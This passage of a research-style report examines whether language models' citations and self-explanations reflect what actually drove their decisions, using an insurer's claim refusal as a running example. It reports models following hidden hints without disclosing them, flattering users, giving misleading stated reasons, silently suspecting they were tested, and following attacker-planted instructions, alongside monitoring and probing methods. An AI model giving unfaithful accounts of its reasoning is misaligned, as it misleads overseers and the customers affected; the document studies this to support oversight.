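using a method that sets most of the weights to zero. The weight w_j is the score of sentence j. This is close to what LIME does for other kinds of model. It works with few runs because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

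ContextCite can reveal influences that a normal citation doesn't show. If a model misreads a passage, that passage still gets a high score, even though no source supports the model's statement. In tests where an attacker had hidden instructions in a document, the method ranked them as the most influential part of the context more than 95% of the time. It might also identify the note on earlier claims as influential, although the model's letter would never cite it.

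Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe several limits:

- **Repeated information:** if several passages contain the same fact, removing one has little effect, and the simple formula may no longer fit.
- **Facts in memory:** a passage can support a statement and still score low because the model didn't need it.
- **Indirect use:** if a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the age follows from the previous sentence, so the method may find no source for it.
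- **Broken text:** removing a sentence can change what "he" refers to in the next one.
- **Cost:** 32 extra runs make the analysis about 32 times as expensive as writing the answer.

Indirect use is a particular problem when checking decisions. The last line of a refusal letter follows from the lines above it, and the method keeps those lines in place when it removes the policy clauses. The result could therefore show no effect from any clause on the words "we therefore refuse your claim", even if the clauses shaped the earlier lines.

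*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for removal tests by testing groups of passages or using a smaller model as a stand-in, though smaller stand-ins reproduce the original model's dependence on each passage less accurately. Later work has tried to turn removal into a pass-or-fail rule. *The Deterministic Horizon* uses the change in probability when a document is removed, and would accept a citation to a paragraph in a compliance case only if removing the paragraph changed the determination. Because this rule adopts the strict reading of causation, it would reject every citation that repeats something the model already had in memory. *ProvenAI* (2026) usefully scores the answer, the citations and the influence of each document separately. It counts a document as influential if removing it changes either the answer or the citations. But removing a cited document always changes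 the citations, so for those documents only a changed answer is informative.

Abbas and colleagues compared removal methods with the results of their edited passages. They calculated how often a method would rank a randomly chosen answer from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer from the passages. Random guessing would score 0.50. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tried, and removing one passage at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. ContextCite measures what contributed to an answer when memory and passages agreed, while the edits measure which the model would follow if they disagreed, so its score doesn't prove that it is wrong.

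The best method scored about 0.79. It compared the model's prediction of the disputed number with all the documents and with none of them. Even this method mostly detected whether the model had the fact in memory. It was too inaccurate to use as a warning, because fewer than half of the claims it flagged as coming from memory came from there.

### Can training make citations faithful?

Rewarding correct answers does not seem to be enough to stop search agents from following planted phrases. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Their developers had trained all three from the same Qwen model by rewarding final answers that matched a reference. The agents followed planted phrases about as often as the original model. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the difference could easily have been due to chance. In the other, R-Search did 3 points worse than the original model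 on RAGTruth.

The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points. That rules out a large improvement, but a smaller one could still be useful, since a 7-point drop on Natural Questions would have halved the original rate. Khan and Bhuyan also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, so the agents may behave differently in normal use. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the agents' rewards did not depend on which passage they cited.

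Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, put influence into the reward. For a statement r and the cited sentences E, they add two quantities:

- necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)
- sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The term log p(r | C) cancels, which leaves

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E).

If the model assigns the statement a probability of 0.5 given only the cited sentences and 0.1 given everything except them, the reward is log 5, or about 1.61. The model proposes up to ten sets of citations for each statement, software picks the set with the highest reward, and further training teaches the model to prefer such sets. Chuang and colleagues had to balance the length of the citations in the training examples, because otherwise the model learned to cite more text instead of choosing better citations.

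On a test with long documents, the combined citation score rose from 73.8 to 79.1 out of 100. But GPT-4o assigned that score by judging whether the cited text supported the statements, so SelfCite rewards influence but reports an improvement in support. Influence and support do overlap. Citing the passages that ContextCite found most influential scored up to 68.9 on the same test, slightly more than asking GPT-4o to write its own citations. Showing that the training made citations more faithful would require measuring influence on new cases before and after training.

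The reward is also less useful when the model's memory agrees with the document. If the model would write the statement with or without the cited text, both probabilities are high, so the reward is close to zero for every candidate and the software has almost no basis for choosing between them.

Other recent training methods have less to do with causation than their descriptions suggest. *C²-Cite* (2026) trains a model to recognise where a citation belongs and link each marker to the right document, which should improve correctness. *ATTRICITE* (2026) rewards a small model for finding the paper that a human author cited in a passage, and describes this as a proxy for one stage of faithful attribution. Since a human wrote the passage, a correct match doesn't show which sources influence the model's own answers.

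Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their experiment as a training signal, by planting phrases during training and penalising the model whenever its citation follows one, but they have not tried it. A model might only learn to ignore stray words at the end of a passage, where they always planted the phrase, without becoming any more likely to cite what it used.

A model could also cite "model memory" as a source when it is not relying on a document, as Wallat and colleagues suggest. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, trained models to do something similar. In one example, the model quotes a document to show that the Treaty on European Union was signed in the Netherlands. It then writes from memory that the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam, with a confidence of 0.8, and cites both. Shen and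 colleagues tested whether such confidence scores matched the accuracy of the recalled facts. But their "citation faithfulness" metric measures whether the reference entails the statement, not whether the model used the source it named.

Such labels could still help an insurer. If a letter marked a sentence about gradual leaks as coming from memory, a handler would know to check it against the policy. But the label would be another self-explanation, so it could also be unfaithful.

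## Do a model's stated reasons match what drove its decision?

The insurer's refusal letter cites clause 4.2 and explains that the plumber found slow corrosion and the policy excludes gradual leaks. The model may have relied on that clause. But if the plumber's wording was ambiguous, the note on earlier claims may have led the model to call the leak gradual. Without the note, it might have judged from the same report that the leak was sudden and approved the claim. The letter would then give part of the real cause but leave out the note, which decided the case.

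### Reasoning before the answer and explaining it afterwards

A model can write its reasons before or after it decides. When it writes a chain of thought first, each new token depends on the text so far, so the reasoning can help cause the decision. If a customer asks for an explanation a week later, the model writes new text about a decision already made. It has only the text the software gives it from the earlier run, and it may produce reasons that fit the case file and the decision letter.

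Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*, distinguish causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, where the account reflects how the model decided. Reasoning must be written before the answer to be causally faithful, but an explanation written afterwards can still be accurate. A chain of thought can also influence the answer while leaving out a factor that affected the decision.

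Reasoning that a model writes before deciding is useful in two ways. A monitor (a person or another model) can read it for warning signs, such as a remark about the customer's earlier claims. It is also a self-explanation, the model's own account of how it reached the decision. A monitor can find warning signs even if that account is poor.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered that a passage about Pope Urban II concerned pilgrimages, but switched to trade routes when the prompt attributed that answer to a Stanford professor. In one test, a monitor correctly judged whether such a hint had changed the answer in all 22 cases (11 changed, 11 unchanged). But every changed case ended in the hinted answer and every unchanged case in the correct one, so a rule that ignored the reasoning and checked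 only the final answer would also have scored 22 out of 22.

### Hints that models follow but don't mention

The Stanford professor example comes from a standard test in which researchers add a biasing cue to a question and see whether the answer changes. If the answer changes but the model's explanation doesn't mention the cue, they count the explanation as unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, describe the models in that work as interpreting the evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seemed predetermined. A 2025 Anthropic study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, extended the test to models trained to reason at length. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports that these models rarely mentioned the cues even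 when the cues had clearly influenced them.

The test no longer works well on the strongest models, because they seldom follow such crude hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the "vanishing signal problem". In an online summary, Mayne and colleagues add that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore the hints reliably and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ignoring the hints is good for the models' answers, but it reveals little about their explanations, because a model has nothing to disclose if the hint never changes its answer.

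Subtler cues still have an effect. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In one scenario, a user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the context reveals the user's politics. The researchers varied whether this information came from the user's message or a tool, and whether it was a plain summary or raw material such as emails. A judge model then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

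They calculated undisclosed influence as

undisclosed = F × (1 − D),

where F is the share of answers that follow the user's preference and D is the share of those in which the reasoning admits the tailoring. If half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning admits it in 60% of those, the undisclosed share is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers.

All 15 models disclosed tailoring less often when the information came from a tool, and less often when it was raw material. The share of tailoring that went undisclosed was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. The insurer's note would probably meet both conditions, because it would reach the model as a raw document fetched by software.

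Some answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence, in which case there was no influence for the reasoning to mention. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but they couldn't rule out coincidence for individual answers.

When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, the gap in undisclosed influence between tool results and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because undisclosed influence from user messages rose. Giving a recent monitor model a model's reasoning as well as its answer helped the monitor slightly with cues in user messages, but made no detectable difference with cues from tools.

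### Larger models and longer explanations

Siegel and colleagues used a less obvious cue, a random word inserted into the question. They checked whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the word. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B was given a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and had to judge whether the man was outdoors. It assigned a 99.8% probability to "the text doesn't settle it". When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it assigned 93.8% to "yes". It gave the plausible explanation that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, but the man was sweeping in the original version too, so this doesn't explain why the answer changed.

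Counting how often explanations mention the words that changed a model's answer rewards length. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question in every explanation, including the irrelevant words. Siegel and colleagues therefore measured the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it, which gives no credit for repeating everything.

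The correlation still depends on how verbose the explanations are and how often the inserted words matter. The study therefore tested both concise and comprehensive explanations, and measured how well being mentioned in an explanation separated decisive words from irrelevant ones in each setting. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Across 75 models from 13 families, larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure. The largest had 72 billion parameters, and the trend may not continue beyond that size. Mayne and colleagues found that faithfulness rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. Hase and Potts found that, before any special training, a monitor reading the reasoning of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model was no better at detecting the influence of hints than when it read the reasoning of a 4-billion-parameter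 one.

An insurer can't fix the problem by requesting longer letters. A letter that lists everything in the file would mention the note on earlier claims, but also the customer's postcode and the plumber's name, and the customer still wouldn't know which of them affected the decision.

### Do explanations help predict what a model will do?

Mayne and colleagues wanted to test explanations without tricking the model. They argue that if an explanation is faithful, people who have read it should be better at forecasting the model's answers to related cases. Researchers call this property simulatability. If a model says it ruled out heart disease because the patient is young, an observer should expect its answer to be more likely to change for an older patient.

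The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features for most datasets.
3. A predictor, also a language model, forecasts the first model's answer to the new case, once with the explanation and once without it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

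If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the normalised simulatability gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Suppose predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them. The explanations remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

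Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Five models, some of them among the 18, predicted the tested models' decisions. On average, every tested model's explanations made these predictions more accurate, with gains of 11% to 36.5%. The gains were largest on diabetes cases (42.8%) and smallest on moral dilemmas (6.0%). In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

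Perfect prediction was impossible because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6%, but even a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have gained only 77.8%. Randomness therefore explains less than half of the shortfall.

An explanation might also help by raising sensible points about heart disease, without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original model's explanations were more useful in all five families, even when the outside models were stronger, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from outside models.

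Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That is plausible, but explanations from other models provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit in every model family. Most of an explanation's predictive value therefore seems to come from reasons that another capable model would also have given. In the insurance example, any competent model could explain a refusal by citing clause 4.2, and that explanation would help predict many of the insurer's decisions without revealing the effect of the note.

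The conference abstract of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls 5% to 15% of the models' explanations "egregiously misleading", meaning that all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading one. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. It isn't clear whether all five would have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may just have been hard to predict.

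GPT-5.2 gave a clearly misleading reason in one case. Asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women, it chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. But there was no general pattern of hidden prejudice. In the income predictions, changes to a person's education or occupation were linked to misleading explanations, while changes to sex, race or age made little difference.

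### The smallest change that would reverse a decision

A customer may ask the narrower question of what would have had to be different for the insurer to pay. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether models can answer this kind of question. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, simple tasks such as predicting from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so they could run each model on all of them and find, for any case, the nearest one that got the opposite answer.

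When asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. In 46% of cases where o3 was asked to turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such answers are true but not much help, because they don't show how small a change would have been enough.

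When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually proposed one that was too small. On the income task, the average share of proposed changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the smallest change in more than 32% of cases on any task, and the average was 15%.

Randomness doesn't explain these failures. The researchers tested one model on 50 differently worded versions of the income task, and 91% of the changes that failed did so on every version. The models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Such mistakes still matter, because a customer told that reporting the leak ten days earlier would have been enough may gather evidence of an earlier report, only for the model to refuse the claim again.

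### Explanations that change with the wording around them

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether models' reports about themselves change when only the surrounding wording changes. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, and rated their distress from 1 to 7 with each action. They could also use a tool described as relieving "processing strain" and resetting them to a neutral state, though it had no effect on the task.

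After using the tool with soothing language, the four models lowered their distress ratings by an average of 1.17 points. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect on all four. Telling the models to ignore the soothing language and report only on their progress did not suppress the effect in two of them.

Szeider accepts that the wording might have changed some internal state, which the ratings then tracked accurately. The test asked about distress, not about reasons for a decision, so it is only indirect evidence about the insurer's letter. It is still a reason to be cautious about similar reports, such as a model's statement that it is 90% confident in a refusal.

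Tapwal and colleagues came closer to testing reasons. They asked five small open-weight models to judge which of two summaries was better. In most tests, the summaries were paraphrases by the same model with essentially the same content. The researchers then labeled the summaries, for example presenting one as written by a language model and the other by older software. Even when the verdict stayed the same, the judges rewrote their explanations, and some adopted language that fitted the label. Such language appeared in about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's, but in no more than about 10% for the other three models.

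The paper also reports an average difference of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations with and without labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the paper's formula, a score above 0.5 would mean that two explanations of the same verdict are less alike than two unrelated texts. That seems implausible, so the results about label-matching language are probably more reliable.

Tapwal and colleagues also showed the judges false labels and then revealed the true ones. The judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries were the same. They changed only 5% to 22% when they had to write down quoted evidence before scoring and could not alter it later. Part of this drop may have come from caution, since these judges declared most pairs a tie when they saw no labels. An insurer could try having its model record evidence before deciding, but as with choosing citations before writing, the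 note on earlier claims could still influence what the model selected.

### Why a helpful explanation can leave out the decisive factor

The gains in prediction are compatible with these failures, because they are averages. Suppose the insurer makes 100 altered versions of the refused claim and asks someone to predict the model's decision on each, with and without the letter:

| What changed in the file | Versions | Correct predictions without the letter | Correct predictions with the letter |
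|---|---|---|---|
| The type of leak or the reporting date | 60 | 40 | 55 |
| Minor details, such as the room | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The note on earlier claims, which the insurer removed | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 85 |

The normalised gain is (0.85 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75), or 40%, which is higher than any of the 18 models achieved. The letter helps because clause 4.2 influences many decisions. But in all ten versions without the note, a reader who trusts the letter expects another refusal, but the model pays the claim. The letter is worse than no explanation for the customer whose claim depended on the note.

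The score also depends on which versions the insurer thinks to include. Leaving out the ten without the note would raise the gain to 75%, and the insurer would see no sign of a problem in the result. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

Their 2025 result is also consistent with this. An observer who learns that a model gives weight to age can predict many of its answers without knowing the exact age at which they change, but naming the smallest change that would reverse an answer requires knowing that age. A model can therefore describe its general tendencies fairly well and still be wrong about what would have reversed a particular decision.

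### Training models to give their real reasons

Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning from which another model could predict their behaviour. In the version with planted cues, the process worked like this:

1. The model answers a question with a cue, such as the user's opinion, and again without it.
2. A second model reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the answer without it.
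3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to be open about the cue's influence.
4. Training makes the rewritten reasoning more likely and the original less likely.

On one set of logic questions, a monitor reading gpt-oss-120b's reasoning caught 12% of the answers influenced by a cue before this training and 87% after it. False alarms stayed below 3%, so the model had not simply learned to cite every cue as an influence. The training did not stop the model from flattering users, but it made the model disclose the flattery in its reasoning. In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and suggested that it wasn't. The trained model reasoned that most people would call it wrong, and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

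Training made predictions about related questions without planted cues only about 2 percentage points more accurate, compared with about 35 points for cues. On two of the four datasets, even that small gain came from more predictable answers, not from better reasoning. Training also did little for cues that argue against an answer. Their score, which combines catching influence with avoiding false alarms, rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. The insurer's note could be either kind of cue, a reason to refuse or a reason not to believe the customer.

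Training can also change a model's behaviour, so the explanations it learned could become outdated. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspective Coupling* by training Qwen3-8B to answer questions of the form "If the cue were removed, how would your answer change?" They took the correct answers from the model's behaviour before training. When its behaviour later shifted, its explanations mostly shifted too. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations and the model gave one of the two, it described its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints in exam questions, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals of user requests.

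The method worked only when a second part of the training discouraged the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Activation patching gave some evidence that the answer and the explanation shared a mechanism, because changes inside the network that affected one also tended to affect the other. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the restraint.

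Guo and colleagues suggest that the training explanations must match the model's current behaviour closely enough. When they added random errors, the effect disappeared once fewer than about 70% of the explanations were right. But the effect persisted with explanations from a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time, so the conditions it requires remain unclear. Each model was also trained on only one type of task, with questions that named the cue.

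Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for causes that nobody had planted. They used one model to find odd behaviour in another and to test possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B wrongly described the range of numbers a short program could return in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigating model renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. The original names had apparently misled Gemma about what the program did.

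Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models on thousands of such experiments to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved on new cases, including planted hints, which the training had not covered. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that had read only the transcript. In a separate test, a model trained on another model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the other model did. This is evidence against the privileged self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues inferred from the small advantage they found, although the two teams set different tasks.

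Training models to write open explanations worked less well. It helped the larger model, but not the smaller one, recognise when a hint had influenced it. On other cases, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

For now, developers seem to have more success training a model to answer "Would you have refused this claim without the note?" than "Why did you refuse this claim?" But the insurer can ask about the note only if it already suspects that the note affected the decision, and it could test that suspicion by removing the note and running the claim again.

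## How can a reviewer check an explanation and its citations?

Removing the note and rerunning the claim requires access to the model, which many reviewers don't have. The refused customer has only the letter, the policy and their own knowledge of the leak. The table orders the checks by the access they need, and checks that need more access generally take more work.

| What the reviewer has | Checks | Who usually has it |
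|---|---|---|
| The letter, the policy and the facts | Look up the source, match the quotation, look for exceptions, apply the rule | The customer, the handler, an outside adviser |
| The trace | Confirm which documents the model received and which steps took place | The insurer |
| The ability to rerun the model | Remove or reverse the cited passage, change facts that shouldn't matter | The insurer, while the same model version is available |
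| The model's parameters | Inspect its internal activity | The developer, or anyone if the parameters are public |

If an early check shows that the refusal was wrong, the insurer should correct it without waiting for the others.

### With the text alone

The reviewer first looks up clause 4.2 in the edition of the policy that covered the customer on the date of the leak. Insurers revise their policies, so the current edition may contain a clause that the customer's edition does not.

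Software can then compare the quotation with the policy character by character, which catches a changed number or a missing "not". A person still has to check where the quotation starts and stops. If clause 4.2 reads "We do not cover gradual leaks, unless clause 4.5 applies", a letter that quotes only the first six words is exact but misleading.

Exceptions can also appear far from the clause they modify. The definitions section may give "gradual" a special meaning, and an endorsement (an amendment to one customer's policy) may delete the exclusion. Searching all the policy documents for "4.2", "gradual", "leak" and "unless" should find most of these.

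To see whether the rule applies, the reviewer lists each condition separately, along with the evidence for it. Suppose the 30 days in clause 4.5 run from the day the customer discovers the leak:

| Condition | Evidence in the file | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| The leak was gradual (clause 4.2) | The plumber found corrosion and damp lasting "several weeks" | Probably |
| The leak was hidden (clause 4.5) | The pipe runs behind a fitted kitchen unit | Probably |
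| The customer reported it within 30 days (clause 4.5) | The customer reported it on 3 March, but the file has no date of discovery | Unknown |

Nobody asked when the customer discovered the leak, so the insurer refused the claim too early. The reviewer can tell this without knowing anything about the model. But if the leak had been in plain view, a refusal caused by the note would still pass all these checks.

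### With the trace

The trace shows whether the model received the documents that the letter cites, and which edition of each. The reviewer should read the final prompt as well as the search results, because software sometimes shortens documents before calling the model. If the software cut clause 4.5, the model couldn't have applied the exception, and the software needs to be fixed.

The reviewer then looks in the trace for each step the letter describes as done. If the letter mentions a check of the reporting date, the trace should contain the database lookup and its result. A lookup that returned an error doesn't count as a check.

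It also helps to list everything in the prompt that the letter leaves out. For this claim, the list might include the plumber's name, the customer's postcode and the note on earlier claims. The note is an obvious one to test, since people, too, might hold earlier claims against a customer.

### Explanations built from the log

Traces of long tasks can exceed 250,000 tokens, far more than a reviewer can read for each case. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, describe a way to write explanations from the log instead of asking the agent to recall what it did:

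1. Software converts the log into a standard sequence of actions and observations, and separates what the agent wrote from what its tools returned.
2. A language model divides the agent's task into separate requirements.
3. For each step, the model proposes which requirements the agent treated as settled, judging by its next action, and what evidence the log contained. Each proposal must point to a logged event.
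4. Ordinary code rejects proposals that point to a missing event or the wrong kind of event, then labels any mismatch between the agent's behaviour and the evidence.
5. A language model turns the result into prose, using only what the structured report contains.

The method has four mismatch labels, which might apply to an insurance claim as follows:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | The agent treats a point as settled without evidence in the log | The letter gives the age of the pipe, which appears nowhere in the file |
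| Missed external evidence | A tool or document settles the point, but the agent treats it as open | The letter asks for a date that the database has already returned |
| Missed internal evidence | The agent's own notes settle the point, but the agent treats it as open | The model writes down the date, then asks for it again |
| Missed recognition | Both kinds of evidence settle the point, but the agent treats it as open | The database returns the date and the model writes it down, but the letter still asks for it |

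The method counts the label "self grounded" as consistent behaviour, even though it means that the only evidence for a point is something the agent itself wrote. If the model writes "this leak looks gradual" and then refuses the claim, the method reports no mismatch. An agent's own account is the weakest kind of evidence in the ranking by Ren and colleagues, so an insurer should treat this label as a warning.

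Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents that had used tools to answer factual questions. They compared its explanations with ones that the same small Gemini model wrote directly from the raw log:

| Result | Built from the structured report | Written directly from the log |
|---|---|---|
| People rated the overall quality positively | 97% | 31% |
| People judged the explanation unfaithful to the trace | 0% | 46% |
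| The model produced no explanation after 20 attempts | 0 of 548 | 99 of 548 |

People rated 32 explanations of the first kind and 26 of the second, all based on the same 12 questions. Some of the 99 failures occurred because the log was too long for the free Gemini plan the researchers used, so those failures are weak evidence of what a paid service could do.

The structured reports matched a human-made reference on 82% of requirements, counted step by step. When the model filled in the same kind of report in one attempt, it matched only 6%. One wrong label or pointer made a whole entry count as wrong, and the reference used the method's own format, so the ratings of the finished explanations are better evidence of how useful the method would be to a reader.

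Both kinds of explanation came from the log, so the experiment shows the benefit of adding structure and checking each pointer. It did not test explanations that agents give from their own recollection.

The structured report can also help a judge model check other explanations. With the report as a reference, a judge flagged 14 of the 16 explanations that people had found unfaithful to the trace. But it greatly overrated overall quality, approving 83% of the explanations written directly from the log, while people approved 22% of them.

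An account built this way is faithful to the trace, but the trace may not reveal the model's internal process. For the refused claim, the account would link the refusal to clause 4.2 and the plumber's report, and every pointer would be correct. The note would appear in the log, but no label would draw attention to it because no requirement concerns it. The method might also miss clause 4.5 unless the list of requirements included checking for exceptions. The insurer could write that list itself instead of leaving it to a model.

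### With the ability to rerun the model

To test whether the note affected the decision, the reviewer reruns the claim with the saved prompt, the same model version and the same settings. The software should replay the logged results of tool calls instead of calling the tools again, because the claims database now lists this claim as refused and a new lookup could put the refusal into the model's context.

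Suppose the reviewer runs four versions of the file 20 times each. The last column gives the 95% range for the true refusal rate, using the Wilson interval:

| Version of the file | Refusals | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| Without clause 4.2 | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| Clause 4.2 reversed, so that the policy covers gradual leaks | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
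| Without the note on earlier claims | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8% to 42% |

The note clearly affects the decision. If it had no effect, a difference as large as 19 refusals against 4 would occur by chance in only about two of every million such tests. At these rates, 100 runs would produce about 95 refusals with the note and 20 without it, so at least 75 of the 95 refusals, or 79%, would have depended on the note. The original refusal was a single run and may have been one that would have happened without the note, but the insurer can no longer present the letter as a full account of the decision.

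The result for clause 4.2 is less clear. If removing the clause had no effect, a gap of two or more refusals would still occur by chance about 60% of the time. If reversing it had no effect, a gap of three or more would occur about 34% of the time. But the clause could still have a moderate effect, since the results are compatible with anything from a slight increase in refusals after removing it to a drop of about 31 percentage points. To reliably detect a drop in the refusal rate from 95% to 85%, the reviewer would need about 140 runs of each version.

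The removal test also reveals little if the model has already learned in training that household policies usually exclude gradual leaks. Telling the model to rely only on the supplied policy may not solve this. Ren and colleagues describe financial forecasting experiments in which models continued to recall past data after researchers told them not to.

Reversing the clause is a better test, because the policy then contradicts what the model has memorized. In 16 of the 20 runs, the model refused a type of claim that the altered policy expressly covered. The reviewer should read those letters. If they still cite clause 4.2 for an exclusion it no longer contains, the citations are wrong. If they cite a general exclusion for wear and tear, the model may have found another ground in the policy.

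Several factors can also work together. The note may have led the model to read "several weeks" as proof of a gradual leak, and clause 4.2 may then have given it grounds to refuse. Changing one factor at a time can miss this, so the reviewer should also remove the note and the clause together. If the model then never refused, the clause might explain the four refusals that remained when only the note was removed. This would be weak evidence, however, because a difference of four refusals would arise by chance in about one test in nine.

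An edit can also make the file inconsistent. Deleting clause 4.2 leaves a gap in the numbering, and the reversed clause grants cover under the heading "Exclusions". The model's answer might change because of these inconsistencies rather than the change in meaning. A reviewer can reduce this problem by correcting the numbering, the heading and any cross-references.

As a control, the reviewer could also replace the note with a harmless one of similar length, such as "customer prefers contact by email". If the model then refuses about 4 times in 20, the content of the original note was probably responsible for the refusals. If it refuses about 19 times in 20, having any note in that position may be enough to cause them.

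The plumber's remark that this was the third leak in a year could explain some of the four refusals that remained without the note. In the recall experiments that Ren and colleagues describe, models also worked out hidden company names and dates from small clues.

The reviewer can also change facts that should make no difference, such as the customer's name, the postcode or the order of the documents. Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing only the presentation of market data, and none of the numbers, shifted the prices that trading agents set. A reviewer who tests 20 irrelevant facts and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each should expect about one false alarm, so any apparent effect needs a second test with new runs.

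These results justify asking a handler to decide this claim again without seeing the note or the model's recommendation. They do not show that the refusal was wrong, because that depends on the policy and the leak. They also do not show how often the note affects other claims.

### What internal inspection can add

The reruns show that the note made refusals more likely, but not how. A specialist with access to the model's parameters could examine its internal activity as it processes the file. Anthropic says one purpose of such research is to find cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from what it is actually doing.

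*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates activations into text. One model, V, describes an activation h in words. A second model, R, is trained to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. Training makes R(V(h)) as close as possible to h, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

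The team used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The tool also picked up user traits that a model could infer from the context, such as occupation. An insurer with a similar tool might find that the model represented the customer as a frequent claimant while processing the plumber's report.

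That would be a useful lead, but a model can represent a fact without using it in a decision. The descriptions may also contain errors, because the training rewards close reconstruction and does not directly reward true statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. A reviewer could likewise remove the suspected fact and rerun the claim.

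Another tool, the probe, is a small classifier that learns to recognise a specific pattern in a model's activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model exploits a flaw in the way its work is scored. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. Building a probe for the note's influence would be a research project rather than a routine check, because an insurer would need many labelled examples. It could get these from claims where removing the note had changed the decision.

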